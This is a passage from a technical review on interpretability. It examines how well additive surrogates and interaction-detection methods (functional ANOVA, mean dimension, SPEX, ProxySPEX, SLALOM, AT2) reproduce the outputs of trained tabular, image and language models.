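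Regularisation can make the curves more consistent by favouring one of the equivalent models, but different penalties favour different ones. In the example with two features, a penalty on large outputs favours x₁ + x₂, because two moderate curves have a smaller sum of squares than one steep curve. A penalty on the correlation between curves, which Siems and colleagues proposed in 2023, would favour 2x₁, because a flat curve isn't correlated with anything. Both models fit the data almost equally well, so the choice of penalty can determine whether x₂ appears to matter.

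## Measurements on trained tabular and image networks

To test how well an additive model can represent a trained network, researchers hold the network fixed, record its outputs on many inputs and fit the additive model to those outputs. Fitting it to the real outcomes instead would reveal more about the task than about the network. On tabular data, additive models of main effects, sometimes with pairwise interactions, have reproduced roughly 90% or more of the variance in a network's outputs. There is less evidence on images, and it is less favourable to additive models.

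### Six tabular networks

Ferrere and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on each of six public datasets. They then built a surrogate for each network from its inputs and outputs alone, using the density-weighted polynomials described in the section on the functional ANOVA. They limited each surrogate to terms of order one or two, dropped the least useful terms automatically and fitted the rest by least squares.

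| Dataset | Cases | Inputs | Network's own score | Highest order kept | Reconstruction R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 20,640 | 8 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Superconductivity | 21,263 | 81 | 0.91 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Census income | 48,842 | 14 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Bike rentals | 17,379 | 8 | 0.85 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Electrical grid | 10,000 | 12 | 0.98 | 2 | 0.95 |
| Pima diabetes | 768 | 8 | 0.73 | 2 | 0.99 |

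The network's own score is its accuracy on classification tasks and its R² on regression tasks.

Ferrere and colleagues do not describe a separate test set for the surrogates. That matters little for house prices, where they had 81 candidate terms and over 20,000 districts. For Pima diabetes they had 741 candidate terms and only 768 patients, so part of the 0.99 may be due to overfitting, even after the selection step. But their orthogonality check suggests that no single pair accounted for as much as 1 per cent of that network's variance, so the network may simply be close to additive.

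### Predicting the grid and describing the network

On the electrical grid data, the unrestricted network scored 0.98 at predicting the grid's stability, and a NAM trained on the same data scored 0.88. The reconstruction R² of 0.95 instead measures how closely a surrogate matches the network, so it could be just as high for a network that predicted the grid badly.

If the first two scores are R² values, which the paper leaves unclear, we can connect the two comparisons. Set the variance of the outcome to 1. The NAM then leaves 0.12 of it unexplained, and the network leaves 0.02. If the network's errors are unrelated to either model's predictions, the mean squared difference between the NAM and the network is 0.10, and the network's variance is 0.98. The NAM would therefore be a surrogate for the network with an R² of about 0.90, even though it wasn't trained on the network's outputs.

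Fitting main effects and pairs directly to the network raises this to 0.95. On the same assumption, that surrogate would score about 0.93 at predicting the grid, close to the 0.94 of a boosted additive model with ten pairs (an EBM) trained on the real outcomes.

### What the missing share may hold

Ferrere and colleagues give three reasons why their surrogates miss some of the variance: interactions of a higher order than they kept, a simple fitting procedure that could be improved, and a deliberate choice not to fit the last few per cent, which they regard as noise. The third reason doesn't suit a description of a trained network, because the network always returns the same output for the same input, so any variance the surrogate misses is part of the network's behaviour.

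Their results for additive models help to separate the first two reasons. A NAM is a sum of curves, so main effects should reproduce it completely, but they reproduced only 94 per cent of the variance of the NAM trained on house prices. The EBM contains nothing beyond pairs, yet main effects and pairs together reproduced only 89 per cent of its variance. Much of the network's missing 12 per cent could therefore be fitting error. On the electrical grid data, the same procedure reproduced 100 per cent of the NAM and 99 per cent of the EBM, so the network's missing 5 per cent there is more likely to be real interactions among three or more inputs.

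Some of the fitting error likely comes from the tanh function, which the method uses to squeeze every input into the range from −1 to 1. Tanh turns a value three standard deviations above average into 0.995 and a value ten standard deviations above into almost exactly 1. The surrogate therefore receives nearly identical inputs in these two cases, even if the network predicts very different prices for them.

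An R² is also an average, so it can be high even when the errors on a few inputs are large. If the missing 12 per cent is spread evenly over the California districts, the surrogate's typical error is 0.35 standard deviations of the network's output, or about $36,000. If it all comes from one district in a hundred, the typical error in those districts is about 3.5 standard deviations. Even the missing 1 per cent for Pima diabetes could come from errors of one standard deviation on eight patients.

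Main effects can also understate the importance of an input that acts mostly through interactions. In the bike-rental network, the second input, which appears to be the weekday, has 2 per cent of the total importance by main effects and 10 per cent by KernelSHAP. The interaction between hour and working day suggested in the previous section would produce this difference, because it largely cancels out in the weekday's average effect but half of it counts towards its Shapley value.

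### Mean dimension

A reconstruction R² depends on how well someone fitted the surrogate. Mean dimension measures how much a network's inputs interact without fitting one. It is the variance-weighted average order from the section on transformers, extended from yes-no inputs to independent inputs of any kind:

mean dimension = Σ over S of |S| × Var(f_S) / Var(f)

A purely additive function has a mean dimension of 1, and interactions raise it.

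Take the Ishigami function, a standard test case with three independent inputs between −π and π:

f = sin(x₁) + 7 sin²(x₂) + 0.1 x₃⁴ sin(x₁)

The main effect of x₁ accounts for 31.4 per cent of the variance, that of x₂ for 44.2 per cent, and the interaction between x₁ and x₃ for the remaining 24.4 per cent. The mean dimension is 1 × 0.314 + 1 × 0.442 + 2 × 0.244 = 1.244. The best additive model has an R² of 0.756. It has no x₃ term because sin(x₁) averages zero for every value of x₃.

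Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo (2022), in *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*, estimate the quantity from a network's outputs on an existing dataset. They take a case x, replace its value of input i with the value from another random case, and record the change in output:

mean dimension = Σ over i of (average squared change for input i) / (2 × Var(f))

This works because replacing input i affects only the terms that contain it, and half the average squared change in the output equals the combined variance of those terms. A term of order three contains three inputs, so its variance enters the sum three times. For each case, the method needs only one extra run per input and doesn't require computing the 2^d terms separately.

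A network that Hahn and colleagues trained on the Ishigami function had a mean dimension of 1.241, almost exactly the function's true value. Another of their networks, trained to imitate a 12-input simulator of radiation doses from buried nuclear waste, had a mean dimension of about 2. The earlier bound guarantees an additive R² of at least 2 minus the mean dimension, so it guarantees nothing here, and main effects could describe that network poorly.

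### Which networks have more interaction

Hahn and colleagues then compared image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object. The number in a network's name is roughly its number of layers, except for LeNet-5, which is much smaller than the rest.

| Network | Mean dimension | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 2.97 | 29.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 5.55 | 21.6 |
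| ResNet-18 | 6.14 | 22.4 |
| ResNet-34 | 6.29 | 21.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 7.65 | 21.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 8.06 | 21.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 7.80 | 22.2 |

Among ResNets, mean dimension rose with depth up to about 50 layers and then levelled off. The differences among the three deepest ResNets may be noise, since a second result for ResNet-101 was 7.91. Mean dimension also rose during training before plateauing.

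The activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit, had no consistent effect on mean dimension. In untrained networks with random weights, ReLU units gave a mean dimension of 1.86 and smoother tanh units gave 1.05. After training on CIFAR-10, LeNet-5 showed the reverse order, with a mean dimension of 2.69 for ReLU and 3.18 for tanh. On the Ishigami data, both kinds of network ended close to the true value. Mean dimension therefore seems to depend more on what a network learns than on its activation function.

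The image figures have several problems. One is that Hahn and colleagues changed principal components rather than individual pixels, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. Principal components are weighted combinations of all the pixels, chosen so that the components are uncorrelated with one another. A function can be additive in pixels but not in these components. For example, with two pixels, x₁² − x₂² is a function of the first pixel plus a function of the second, but it also equals (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂), a pure interaction between the sum and the difference of the pixels.

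Principal components can also remain dependent on one another in nonlinear ways. Every non-constant term has an order of at least 1, so with independent inputs the mean dimension can't be below 1. Yet some layers in LeNet-5 had averages of 0.79 and 0.89, probably because the components were not independent. If so, the values for whole networks could also be inaccurate.

The output they analysed was the training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The loss combines the scores of all ten classes through exponentials and a logarithm, so it would contain interactions even if every class score were additive.

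A mean dimension near 8 doesn't determine the additive R² either. Each image has 3,072 inputs, so a network could have that mean dimension and still be 99.8 per cent additive if the rest of its variance came from a single interaction among a very large number of inputs, though this is very unlikely.

### Neural-ANOVA

Sampling can only approximate the averages that define the functional ANOVA terms. *Neural-ANOVA* (Limmer, Udluft and Otte, 2024) computes them exactly, but only for a network trained for the purpose.

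With two inputs, they train a network N so that its mixed derivative ∂²N/∂x₁∂x₂, rather than N itself, fits the data. Call that derivative f. Its integral over a rectangle from l₁ to u₁ and from l₂ to u₂ is then

N(u₁,u₂) − N(l₁,u₂) − N(u₁,l₂) + N(l₁,l₂)

This is the four-point test applied to N. You average f over x₂ alone by differentiating N with respect to x₁ and taking the difference between the two ends of x₂'s range. Subtracting the constant leaves the main effect of x₁. A full integral over K inputs takes 2^K evaluations, or 256 for eight inputs.

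On the Ishigami function, the estimated variance shares were 0.305, 0.439 and 0.256, close to the true 0.314, 0.442 and 0.244. The next table gives the test root mean squared error when Limmer and colleagues kept terms up to a given order. The piston data come from a known formula with seven inputs, and the other datasets are real measurements.

| Dataset | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | All orders | Ordinary network |
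|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piston | 0.0394 | 0.0162 | 0.0030 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Airfoil noise | 0.167 | 0.119 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.044 |
| Power plant | 0.0595 | 0.0577 | 0.0574 | 0.0573 | 0.0533 |
| Concrete strength | 0.151 | 0.106 | 0.104 | 0.103 | 0.074 |

Adding pairwise terms brought the largest improvement on all four datasets. On the airfoil data, they accounted for about 70 per cent of the drop in squared error from order one to all orders. But the complete model still had twice the error of an ordinary network on this dataset, so its terms describe a less accurate predictor.

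Limmer and colleagues suggest using the method on trained networks as well. An existing network wasn't trained through its mixed derivative, so you would first have to train a new one to copy its outputs. The integrals would be exact for the copy, but the copy could still differ from the original. They also treat the inputs as independent and uniform over a box, which again raises the problem of input combinations that never occur.

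The method also has practical limits. It was fast and stable enough up to about ten inputs, and training it on the piston data took seven times as long as training an ordinary network. A few runs on real data diverged, and Limmer and colleagues excluded them. ReLU units worked badly, probably because their mixed derivatives vanish.

### NObSP

Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, take an existing network and use its internal representations. In most networks, the output is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer, so all the nonlinearity comes earlier. To get the curve for one feature, their method does the following:

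1. Run the network on many cases with that feature at its real value and all other features at their averages, and record the activations in the last hidden layer.
2. Run it again with that feature at its average and the others at their real values.
3. Use the activations from step 2 to predict the network's ordinary outputs by regression, and keep only the part that they can't predict. Do the same to the activations from step 1.
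4. Fit the remaining outputs with the remaining activations. Apply the resulting coefficients to the original activations from step 1, which gives a curve that depends on one feature only.

Step 3 avoids attributing the same part of the output to two features. The result is an oblique projection, which removes the other features' representations even when they overlap with the chosen feature's.

Caicedo and colleagues tested the method on data from |x₁| + x₂³ + exp(x₃) + sin(2x₄) plus a little noise, with a fifth feature that had no effect. The recovered curves matched the true ones with an R² of 0.989, compared with 0.966 for KernelSHAP and 0.922 for Integrated Gradients. The sum of the curves reproduced the network's output with an R² of 0.975.

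They attribute the missing 2.5 per cent to interactions, but the planted function has none. Either the network learned interactions that weren't in the data, or the projection missed part of the network's main effects. KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients reproduced the output perfectly, but their attributions add up to the output for any network, so their perfect scores aren't evidence that this network is additive.

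The projection can miss a main effect completely. Suppose a network's last hidden layer has a single unit, which computes x₁ × x₂², and both inputs are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Because x₂² averages 1, the functional ANOVA's main effect for x₁ is x₁ itself, which accounts for a third of the unit's variance. But step 1 sets x₂ to 0, so the unit is 0 for every value of x₁, and the curve for x₁ is flat. A real network has many units and would rarely fail this badly, but the example shows that these curves aren't always the functional ANOVA's main effects.

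On real tabular data, Caicedo and colleagues checked whether removing the features with the largest contributions also changed the output most. The rank correlation was 0.88 on California house prices, below KernelSHAP's 0.93 and Integrated Gradients' 0.99. Rank correlation measures the order of the features, so it can be high even if the sum of the curves is far from the network's output. The size of the remainder would be more informative here, but they found it difficult to interpret in preliminary experiments.

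A version of the method for image networks treats internal channels as the features. In many of these networks, each class score is exactly a weighted sum of the channels' average activations, so it is additive in the channels by design. As with the bird attributes in the previous section, this doesn't make the network additive in pixels.

### Why images may be different

*InstaSHAP* (2025) reports that additive models perform worse than deep networks on images, and offers two possible explanations. The additive models may have been poorly trained, in which case better training would close the gap, or recognising images may require interactions that no additive model can represent. If the second explanation is right, people who trust SHAP values on images would be relying on an additive summary of a function that is far from additive.

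There is a simple reason to think that better training can't close the whole gap. Suppose that a score is additive in pixels and stays the same when you slide the whole image in any direction, with pixels that leave at one edge returning at the opposite edge. Averaging the score over all possible shifts doesn't change it, but it replaces the separate pixel curves with one shared curve h:

score = constant + h(x₁) + h(x₂) + … + h(x_d)

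If an additive model treats every pixel position the same way, it gives a photograph of a cat the same score as a random shuffle of the same pixels. An additive model can therefore recognise a shape only by relying on where it appears. Deep networks tolerate at least small shifts, so they can't be fully additive in pixels.

The argument doesn't show how large the gap is. Objects in datasets such as CIFAR-10 are usually near the centre of the image, so an additive model can use position. It can also do better when the features are larger patches, because each patch can contain a recognisable part of an object.

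Researchers could test the two explanations by fitting the same additive model twice, once to a deep network's scores on partly hidden images and once to a known additive function of the same patches. If the model recovered the known function but not the network's scores, poor training would be an unlikely explanation.

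## Masking tokens in trained language models

Researchers test whether a language model is additive by hiding parts of a text and checking whether the effects add up. When they hide each word or sentence with a probability of one half, additive surrogates explain about 30 to 85 per cent of the variance in the output, less than for most of the tabular networks in the previous section. Adding interactions usually improves the fit noticeably, but on long texts much of the variance remains unexplained.

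### One text at a time

Most of these tests follow the same steps:

1. Take one text and divide it into words or sentences.
2. Hide a random subset of them, run the model and record one number. Repeat this many times.
3. Fit a surrogate that predicts the number from which parts are visible.
4. Test the surrogate on new random masks.

For a classifier, the number is usually the score of one class. For a model that writes answers, it usually measures how probable the original answer is when the model receives only the masked text. The resulting surrogate describes masked versions of that one text, so each new text needs its own runs and fit.

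If the experimenter hides each part independently with probability one half, the best additive R² equals the share of variance in the main effects (see the section on the functional ANOVA). But nearly all the masked texts are missing about half their parts. For a text of 100 words, the chance that a random mask hides ten words or fewer is about 2 in 10¹⁷. A high R² on such masks therefore doesn't show that the surrogate can predict the effect of a light edit to the original text.

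The tests in this section use models from 2025 or earlier, most with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The numbers may differ for the much larger models of 2026.

### Deleting words or replacing them

Deleting a token can have the opposite effect on a model's output from replacing it with a placeholder, because only deletion shortens the text. Suppose a model outputs the average value of 100 tokens, the average is 2, and one token has a value of 1. Replacing that token with a placeholder whose value is zero lowers the output by 0.01, but deleting it raises the output by about 0.01 because the token was below average.

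The choice can also determine whether the model is additive. With the placeholder, the output is always the sum of the visible values divided by 100, so the model is exactly additive. With deletion, the output is the same sum divided by the number of remaining tokens, so the model isn't additive.

How much this matters depends on the masks. If you delete each word of a 1,000-word text with probability one half, the number of words left is nearly always between about 450 and 550. The averaging model divides by this number, which hardly varies, so an additive surrogate for the model would have an R² of about 0.999. Deleting words from long texts in this way is therefore a poor test of the failure of additivity that Leemann and colleagues proved, which depends on texts of different lengths.

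The studies below mask tokens in different ways. The two that search for interactions replace words with placeholders, Leemann and colleagues delete tokens, and a fourth study leaves the tokens in place but stops the rest of the text from attending to them. Blocking attention resembles deletion because the attention weights are shared among fewer tokens, but the remaining tokens keep their original positions. Errors measured under different masking schemes can't be compared directly.

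### How SPEX finds interactions

A text of 1,000 words has about 500,000 pairs of words and 166 million triples, which is too many to fit. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) therefore assumes that only a few sets of words have large effects. In one of its examples, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that give each word a single score credit "never" and "fails" separately with positive sentiment, although the positive meaning comes from the two together.

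SPEX searches for the large coefficients of the Boolean Fourier transform, which has one coefficient for every set of words. It works as follows:

1. Draw eight random masks and combine them in every possible way, which gives 256 masks. Run the model on all of them and take the Fourier transform of the outputs. This produces 256 totals, and the coefficient of every possible set of words goes into exactly one of them. If few coefficients are large, many totals contain only one large coefficient.
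2. Find out which set that coefficient belongs to. Choose a group of words, switch each of them between visible and hidden in all 256 masks, and run the model again. The coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the switched words.
3. Repeat step 2 with other groups until the sign changes identify the set.
4. Estimate the coefficient and subtract it from the totals. This may leave another total with only one large coefficient, so go back and look again.

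Suppose a large total changes sign when you switch either "not" or "good", but stays the same when you switch any other word. Then the coefficient must belong to that pair.

Kang and colleagues choose the groups of words to switch with a BCH code, an error-correcting code from digital communications. For a 1,000-word text, the code can identify any set of up to five words in about 55 rounds, whereas switching words one at a time would take 1,000. They also repeat the procedure with three different collections of 256 masks, because two large coefficients that share a total in one collection usually fall into different totals in another. A text of about 1,000 words therefore needs 3 × 256 × 56, or 43,008, runs of the model.

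The small coefficients in a total act as noise and can make some of the sign changes misleading. In the basic decoder, the number of words in the set plus the number of misleading signs must not exceed five. The decoder can therefore recover a pair despite three misleading signs, but it can recover a set of five words only if none of the signs are misleading. Kang and colleagues add a decoder that also tries the most likely corrections, which helps, but SPEX should still find small sets more reliably than large ones.

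### How much the main effects reproduce

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three sets of text. The first was 160 film reviews of 8 to 2,047 words, which they gave to a version of DistilBERT trained to classify reviews by sentiment, recording the score of the positive class. The other two were question-answering datasets, HotpotQA and DROP, which they gave to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, recording how well it predicted its own original answer. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and they treated each sentence as an input. DROP questions may require adding or sorting numbers from a passage, and they treated each word as an input.

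They measured R² on 10,000 random masks per text. The table's additive column is a penalised least-squares fit with one effect per input, and the next column adds an effect for every pair of inputs. LIME's R² was within 0.02 of the additive column's in all of these rows. A dash means there were too many pairs to fit.

| Data | Inputs | SHAP | Additive | All pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
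| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | −0.25 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Film reviews | 256–511 words | −6.77 | 0.62 | – | 0.76 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | −17.31 | 0.59 | – | 0.71 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | −0.07 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP | 128–255 words | 0.14 | 0.43 | – | 0.67 |
| DROP | 256–511 words | −5.29 | 0.44 | – | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | −1.09 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
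| HotpotQA | 32–63 sentences | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | −0.31 | 0.53 | – | 0.63 |

For the shortest texts, Kang and colleagues also fitted all sets of three and four inputs, so the variance can be divided by order. In the short film reviews, main effects account for 84 per cent, pairs for about 12, triples for 3 and sets of four for 1. In HotpotQA the figures are 38, 25, 14 and 7 per cent, and the remaining 16 per cent comes from larger sets or fitting error. The average order is about 1.2 for the reviews and, if all of the remainder comes from larger sets, at least 2.4 for HotpotQA. This difference fits the tasks, since a short review often contains separate signs of approval or disapproval, while a HotpotQA question requires the model to combine sentences.

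SPEX's perfect score on the shortest reviews is weaker evidence than it seems, because its training runs almost certainly include every mask in the test. A text of 11 words has only 2,048 possible masks, and SPEX uses more than 16,000 runs. The pairwise model's score of 0.96 is better evidence, because that model has only 67 coefficients for 11 words and couldn't memorise all the outputs.

On the longest reviews, additive models miss about 41 per cent of the variance. With about 43,000 runs and at most 2,047 effects to estimate, sampling noise should account for at most about two percentage points of this in an ordinary least-squares fit. Interactions must therefore account for nearly 40 per cent of the variance under this kind of masking. SPEX recovers less than a third of that, presumably because the rest is spread over many small terms or over sets too large for it to find.

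SPEX's surrogates are compact. For the longest reviews, they had 82 terms on average, far fewer than the number of words, yet they fitted better than additive models with over a thousand effects. If a few interactions matter and most words don't, a model with interactions can need fewer terms than one that assigns a number to every word.

Other methods sometimes did better than SPEX. On HotpotQA texts of 32 to 63 sentences, fitting all pairs did slightly better. With 16 to 31 sentences, fitting all triples gave an R² of 0.72, against 0.67 for SPEX. The main advantage of SPEX is that it can still run when there are too many pairs or triples to list.

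There is some evidence that the interactions are meaningful to human readers. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. Kang and colleagues also changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is moving away from the five people, leaving no reason to pull the lever. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered correctly only 11.8 per cent of the time. SPEX gave negative effects to many words in the prompt's last sentence, which warned that pulling the lever could cause physical strain, while SHAP gave most of them positive effects. When Kang and colleagues removed the sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8 per cent, which supports SPEX's account, although this is only one prompt.

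### Why SHAP scores below zero

Kang and colleagues are not surprised by SHAP's negative R² values, because Shapley values are meant to divide up the model's output for the full text, not to predict its outputs for masked versions.

The length of the text makes this difference in aims much more visible. Any surrogate's score can be written as

R² = (R² with the best constant) − (average error)² / (variance of the output)

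SHAP's surrogate must match the model on the fully hidden text and on the full text. Since each word is visible half the time, the surrogate's average prediction is exactly halfway between those two outputs. The model's average on half-masked texts may differ. For example, the model may already rate a review as clearly positive when half its words are missing.

Suppose the average is off by 10 per cent of the difference between the two extreme outputs, and all words have roughly equal effects. With ten words, the outputs for random masks have a standard deviation of about 16 per cent of that difference, so the error lowers R² by 0.4. With 1,000 words, the random effects largely cancel, so the standard deviation is only 1.6 per cent and the same error lowers R² by 40.

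Refitting the constant would remove this part of the error without changing any Shapley value, but other errors would remain. KernelSHAP gives extra weight to masks that hide very few or nearly all of the words, which are rare in the test, and its estimates become noisier as texts get longer. R² also has no lower limit, so a few texts with very poor fits can dominate an average. For these reasons, SHAP's scores are a poor measure of how well additive surrogates can perform. A fit that minimises squared error on the kind of masks used in the test is a fairer baseline.

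### ProxySPEX: fitting trees first

Running a large model tens of thousands of times per text takes a lot of compute. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs about tenfold by using a pattern in SPEX's results. When a large set of words has a big coefficient, some of its subsets usually do too.

They measure this with the direct subset rate. They list the sets of words with the k largest coefficients, calculate what fraction of each set's subsets with exactly one word removed are also on the list, and average these fractions. For example, if the four largest coefficients belong to the empty set, word 1, word 2 and the pair of words 1 and 3, the first three sets score 1 and the pair scores one half, because word 1 is on the list and word 3 isn't. The rate is then 7/8. In 20 examples each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, the rate was above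 80 per cent for every list length they tried.

That number alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because any word by itself scores 1 as long as the constant is on the list. A list of 100 coefficients, made up of the constant, 70 single words and 29 pairs, would have a rate of about 0.86 even if every pair had only one of its two words on the list. More convincingly, nearly all the sets passed a stricter test, which is whether you can build the set by adding one word at a time without ever leaving the list.

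Part of the pattern also comes from the Fourier transform itself. A function that is 1 only when three words are all visible has equally large coefficients for the triple, its three pairs and its three single words. We would expect this pattern if models respond to such combinations, but it doesn't show that a model responds separately to each smaller combination.

The pattern suits boosted trees. Each tree splits on one word first and then on a second word within each branch, so it builds larger interactions out of smaller ones. ProxySPEX has four steps:

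1. Run the language model on random masks.
2. Fit boosted trees to the outputs.
3. Convert the trees exactly into Fourier coefficients.
4. Keep the largest coefficients and, if this improves the fit on held-out runs, re-estimate them by regression.

Step 3 needs no further runs of the language model. At each split, half the sum of the two branches' coefficients gives the coefficients without the split word, and half their difference gives the coefficients with that word added.

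In the "not good" model from the earlier sections, u is 1 for a hidden word and −1 for a visible one, and a tree could split on "not" first. If "not" is hidden, the score is 0 without "good" and 2 with it, which is 1 − u_good. If "not" is visible, the scores are −1 and −3, which is −2 + u_good. Half the sum of these two expressions is −0.5 + 0·u_good, and half their difference is 1.5 − u_good. Multiplying the half-difference by u_not and adding the half-sum gives −0.5 + 0·u_good + 1.5·u_not − u_good·u_not, the same expansion as before.

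### Where the additive fit stops improving

Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with SPEX and with an additive surrogate fitted by the LASSO, on four kinds of data:

| Data | Examples | Inputs | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 20 | 256–512 words | DistilBERT |
| HotpotQA | 50 | 64–128 sentences | Llama (3 or 8 billion parameters) |
| DROP | 50 | 256–512 words | Llama (3 or 8 billion parameters) |
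| Captioned photographs | 50 | 60–85 words and image patches | CLIP, which matches images to text |

The size of the Llama models is uncertain because the paper's main text and appendix name different versions. A text of n words needed between 2 and 8 times n × log₂(n) runs, so a 256-word review needed between 4,096 and 16,384.

With few runs, the LASSO did nearly as well as ProxySPEX, but it levelled off with more runs while ProxySPEX kept improving. An additive surrogate can represent only main effects, which limits how faithful it can be. In the results of Kang and colleagues, that limit is about 0.62 for reviews of this length.

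Averaged over the datasets, ProxySPEX was about 15 to 25 per cent more faithful than the LASSO, depending on the number of runs, probably in relative terms. For comparison, SPEX's improvement from 0.62 to 0.76 on reviews of 256 to 511 words is 14 percentage points, or 23 per cent in relative terms. It substantially reduces the unexplained variance, from 38 to 24 per cent, but the remainder is still large.

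SPEX often did worse than the LASSO when both had few runs, even though only SPEX's surrogate can represent interactions. A more flexible surrogate is more faithful only if there is enough data to find the right terms. A low score for an interaction method can therefore mean that its search failed, not necessarily that the model has few interactions.

For film reviews and captioned photographs, about 200 coefficients were enough to match the R² of the complete set extracted from the trees. An additive surrogate with one effect per word would need twice as many for a 400-word review. The photographs had at most 85 inputs, so an additive description of them would be shorter but fit less well.

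The trees work less well when a set of inputs interacts but its smaller subsets have no effects of their own. Butler and colleagues generated artificial functions from ten random sets of five inputs, with no smaller terms, and the boosted trees had trouble fitting them. Splitting on one input from such a set doesn't improve the fit, because that input has no effect on average until the tree has split on the other four. If a language model had many interactions like this, ProxySPEX would miss them, but its R² on new masks would be low, so the failure would at least be detectable.

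### Deleting tokens from reviews

Leemann and colleagues tested SLALOM, their surrogate that gives each token a value and an importance, on much smaller changes to the text. They deleted up to ten random tokens from a review and used each explanation to predict the change in the log odds. They had trained the models themselves, using versions of BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 with two layers for film reviews and six for restaurant reviews.

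SLALOM's squared error was up to 70 per cent lower than that of its closest competitor, layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network to divide the output among the tokens. LIME and SHAP had errors similar to that competitor's. Leemann and colleagues suggest that these errors may be close to the lowest any linear surrogate can achieve.

Some of the 70 per cent may come from the choice of training data. This version of SLALOM was fitted to copies of the same review with up to five tokens deleted, which closely resemble the test. KernelSHAP gives considerable weight to nearly empty texts, and layer-wise relevance propagation isn't fitted to deletions at all. An additive model fitted by least squares to the same lightly edited copies would be a fairer competitor, but none was included.

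Simple averaging also can't explain such a large gap in long texts. If 200 tokens receive equal attention, deleting ten makes an additive explanation wrong by only about 5 per cent. The advantage of a softmax would be much larger if a few tokens received most of the attention. For example, if one token has half the total weight, deleting it doubles the weight of every other token, which an additive surrogate can't represent.

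On the film reviews, Leemann and colleagues also scored how well each method ranks tokens. The score depends on how the model's output changes as tokens are added or removed in order of their attributions. (The table's caption describes removal, but the main text describes addition.) Lower scores are better. For SLALOM, they converted the attributions to one number per token, as described earlier.

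| Method | BERT | DistilBERT | GPT-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLALOM, fitted to light deletions | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.050 | 0.032 |
| SHAP | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.042 | 0.032 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.030 | 0.023 | 0.069 | 0.041 |
| LIME | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.230 | 0.094 |

SHAP ranks words by importance as well as SLALOM on average, and better on GPT-2, even though SLALOM predicted the effects of deletion much more accurately. This is possible because ranking uses only the order of the scores. Multiplying every SHAP value by ten would make the predicted effects ten times as large without changing the ranking. Additive scores can therefore be good enough to find the most important words but still poorly predict what the model will do without them.

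SLALOM's two numbers per token, a value and an importance, are also meant to capture different things, though the evidence for this is mixed. The values agreed fairly well with the scores of a simple word-counting classifier (rank correlation 0.64), while the importances agreed less (0.34). But when Leemann and colleagues used both to predict which words human readers had marked as relevant, the importances did barely better than the values (AUC 0.724 against 0.716). For BLOOM, a larger model with 7.1 billion parameters, the values did better.

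### Additive scores for citing sources

The best practical case for additive surrogates comes from tools that show which parts of a document a language model used. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes ContextCite, an earlier tool from the same group. ContextCite hides each sentence of the document with probability one half, records the log odds of the model's original answer, and fits an additive surrogate with the LASSO. Each coefficient scores one sentence, and the highest-scoring sentences can serve as citations.

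The LASSO sets many coefficients to exactly zero, which works well here because a language model often relies on only a few sentences to produce a particular statement. ContextCite can therefore use fewer runs than there are sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it with 32 to 256 runs per text, compared with thousands for ProxySPEX and tens of thousands for SPEX.

Even 32 extra runs for every answer may be too expensive, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed AT2, short for Attribution with Attention, which reuses what it learned from earlier texts. The score of a source is

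score = Σ over all heads of θ_head × (that head's attention to the source)

where the attention is summed over the tokens of the source and averaged over the tokens of the answer. A model such as Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and therefore 1,024 coefficients θ. Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned them from 2,000 texts with 32 random masks each, or 64,000 runs in total. After that, scoring a new text took less than half the time of a single run of the model.

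The coefficients matter because attention heads have different functions. In one example, the question was about the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. One head attended strongly to the three distances he had kicked, while two others attended to apparently unrelated words. Averaging attention over all heads, a common shortcut, worked poorly for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. AT2 did about as well on that model as surrogates fitted separately to each text with many masks, and it outperformed a gradient-based method.

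Cohen-Wang and colleagues got similar results for Llama-3.1-8B on news summaries and question answering. They also tested a small DeepSeek reasoning model, tracing its final answer back to its written intermediate thoughts. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

AT2 is additive only within a single text. Attention weights depend on the whole text, so the same sentence can get a different score in another document, which makes AT2 more flexible than a GAM with fixed effects. But within each text, AT2 predicts the effect of hiding several sources by adding their scores, so it can't represent an interaction between two sentences. Surrogates fitted to each text, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues call "an oracle of sorts" for AT2, have the same limitation.

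Their measures of accuracy are also more lenient than R². One is the drop in the log-probability of the answer after removing the five sources with the highest scores. The other is the linear datamodeling score, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random masks. They defend assuming a linear surrogate by citing evidence that such surrogates can do well on this second score.

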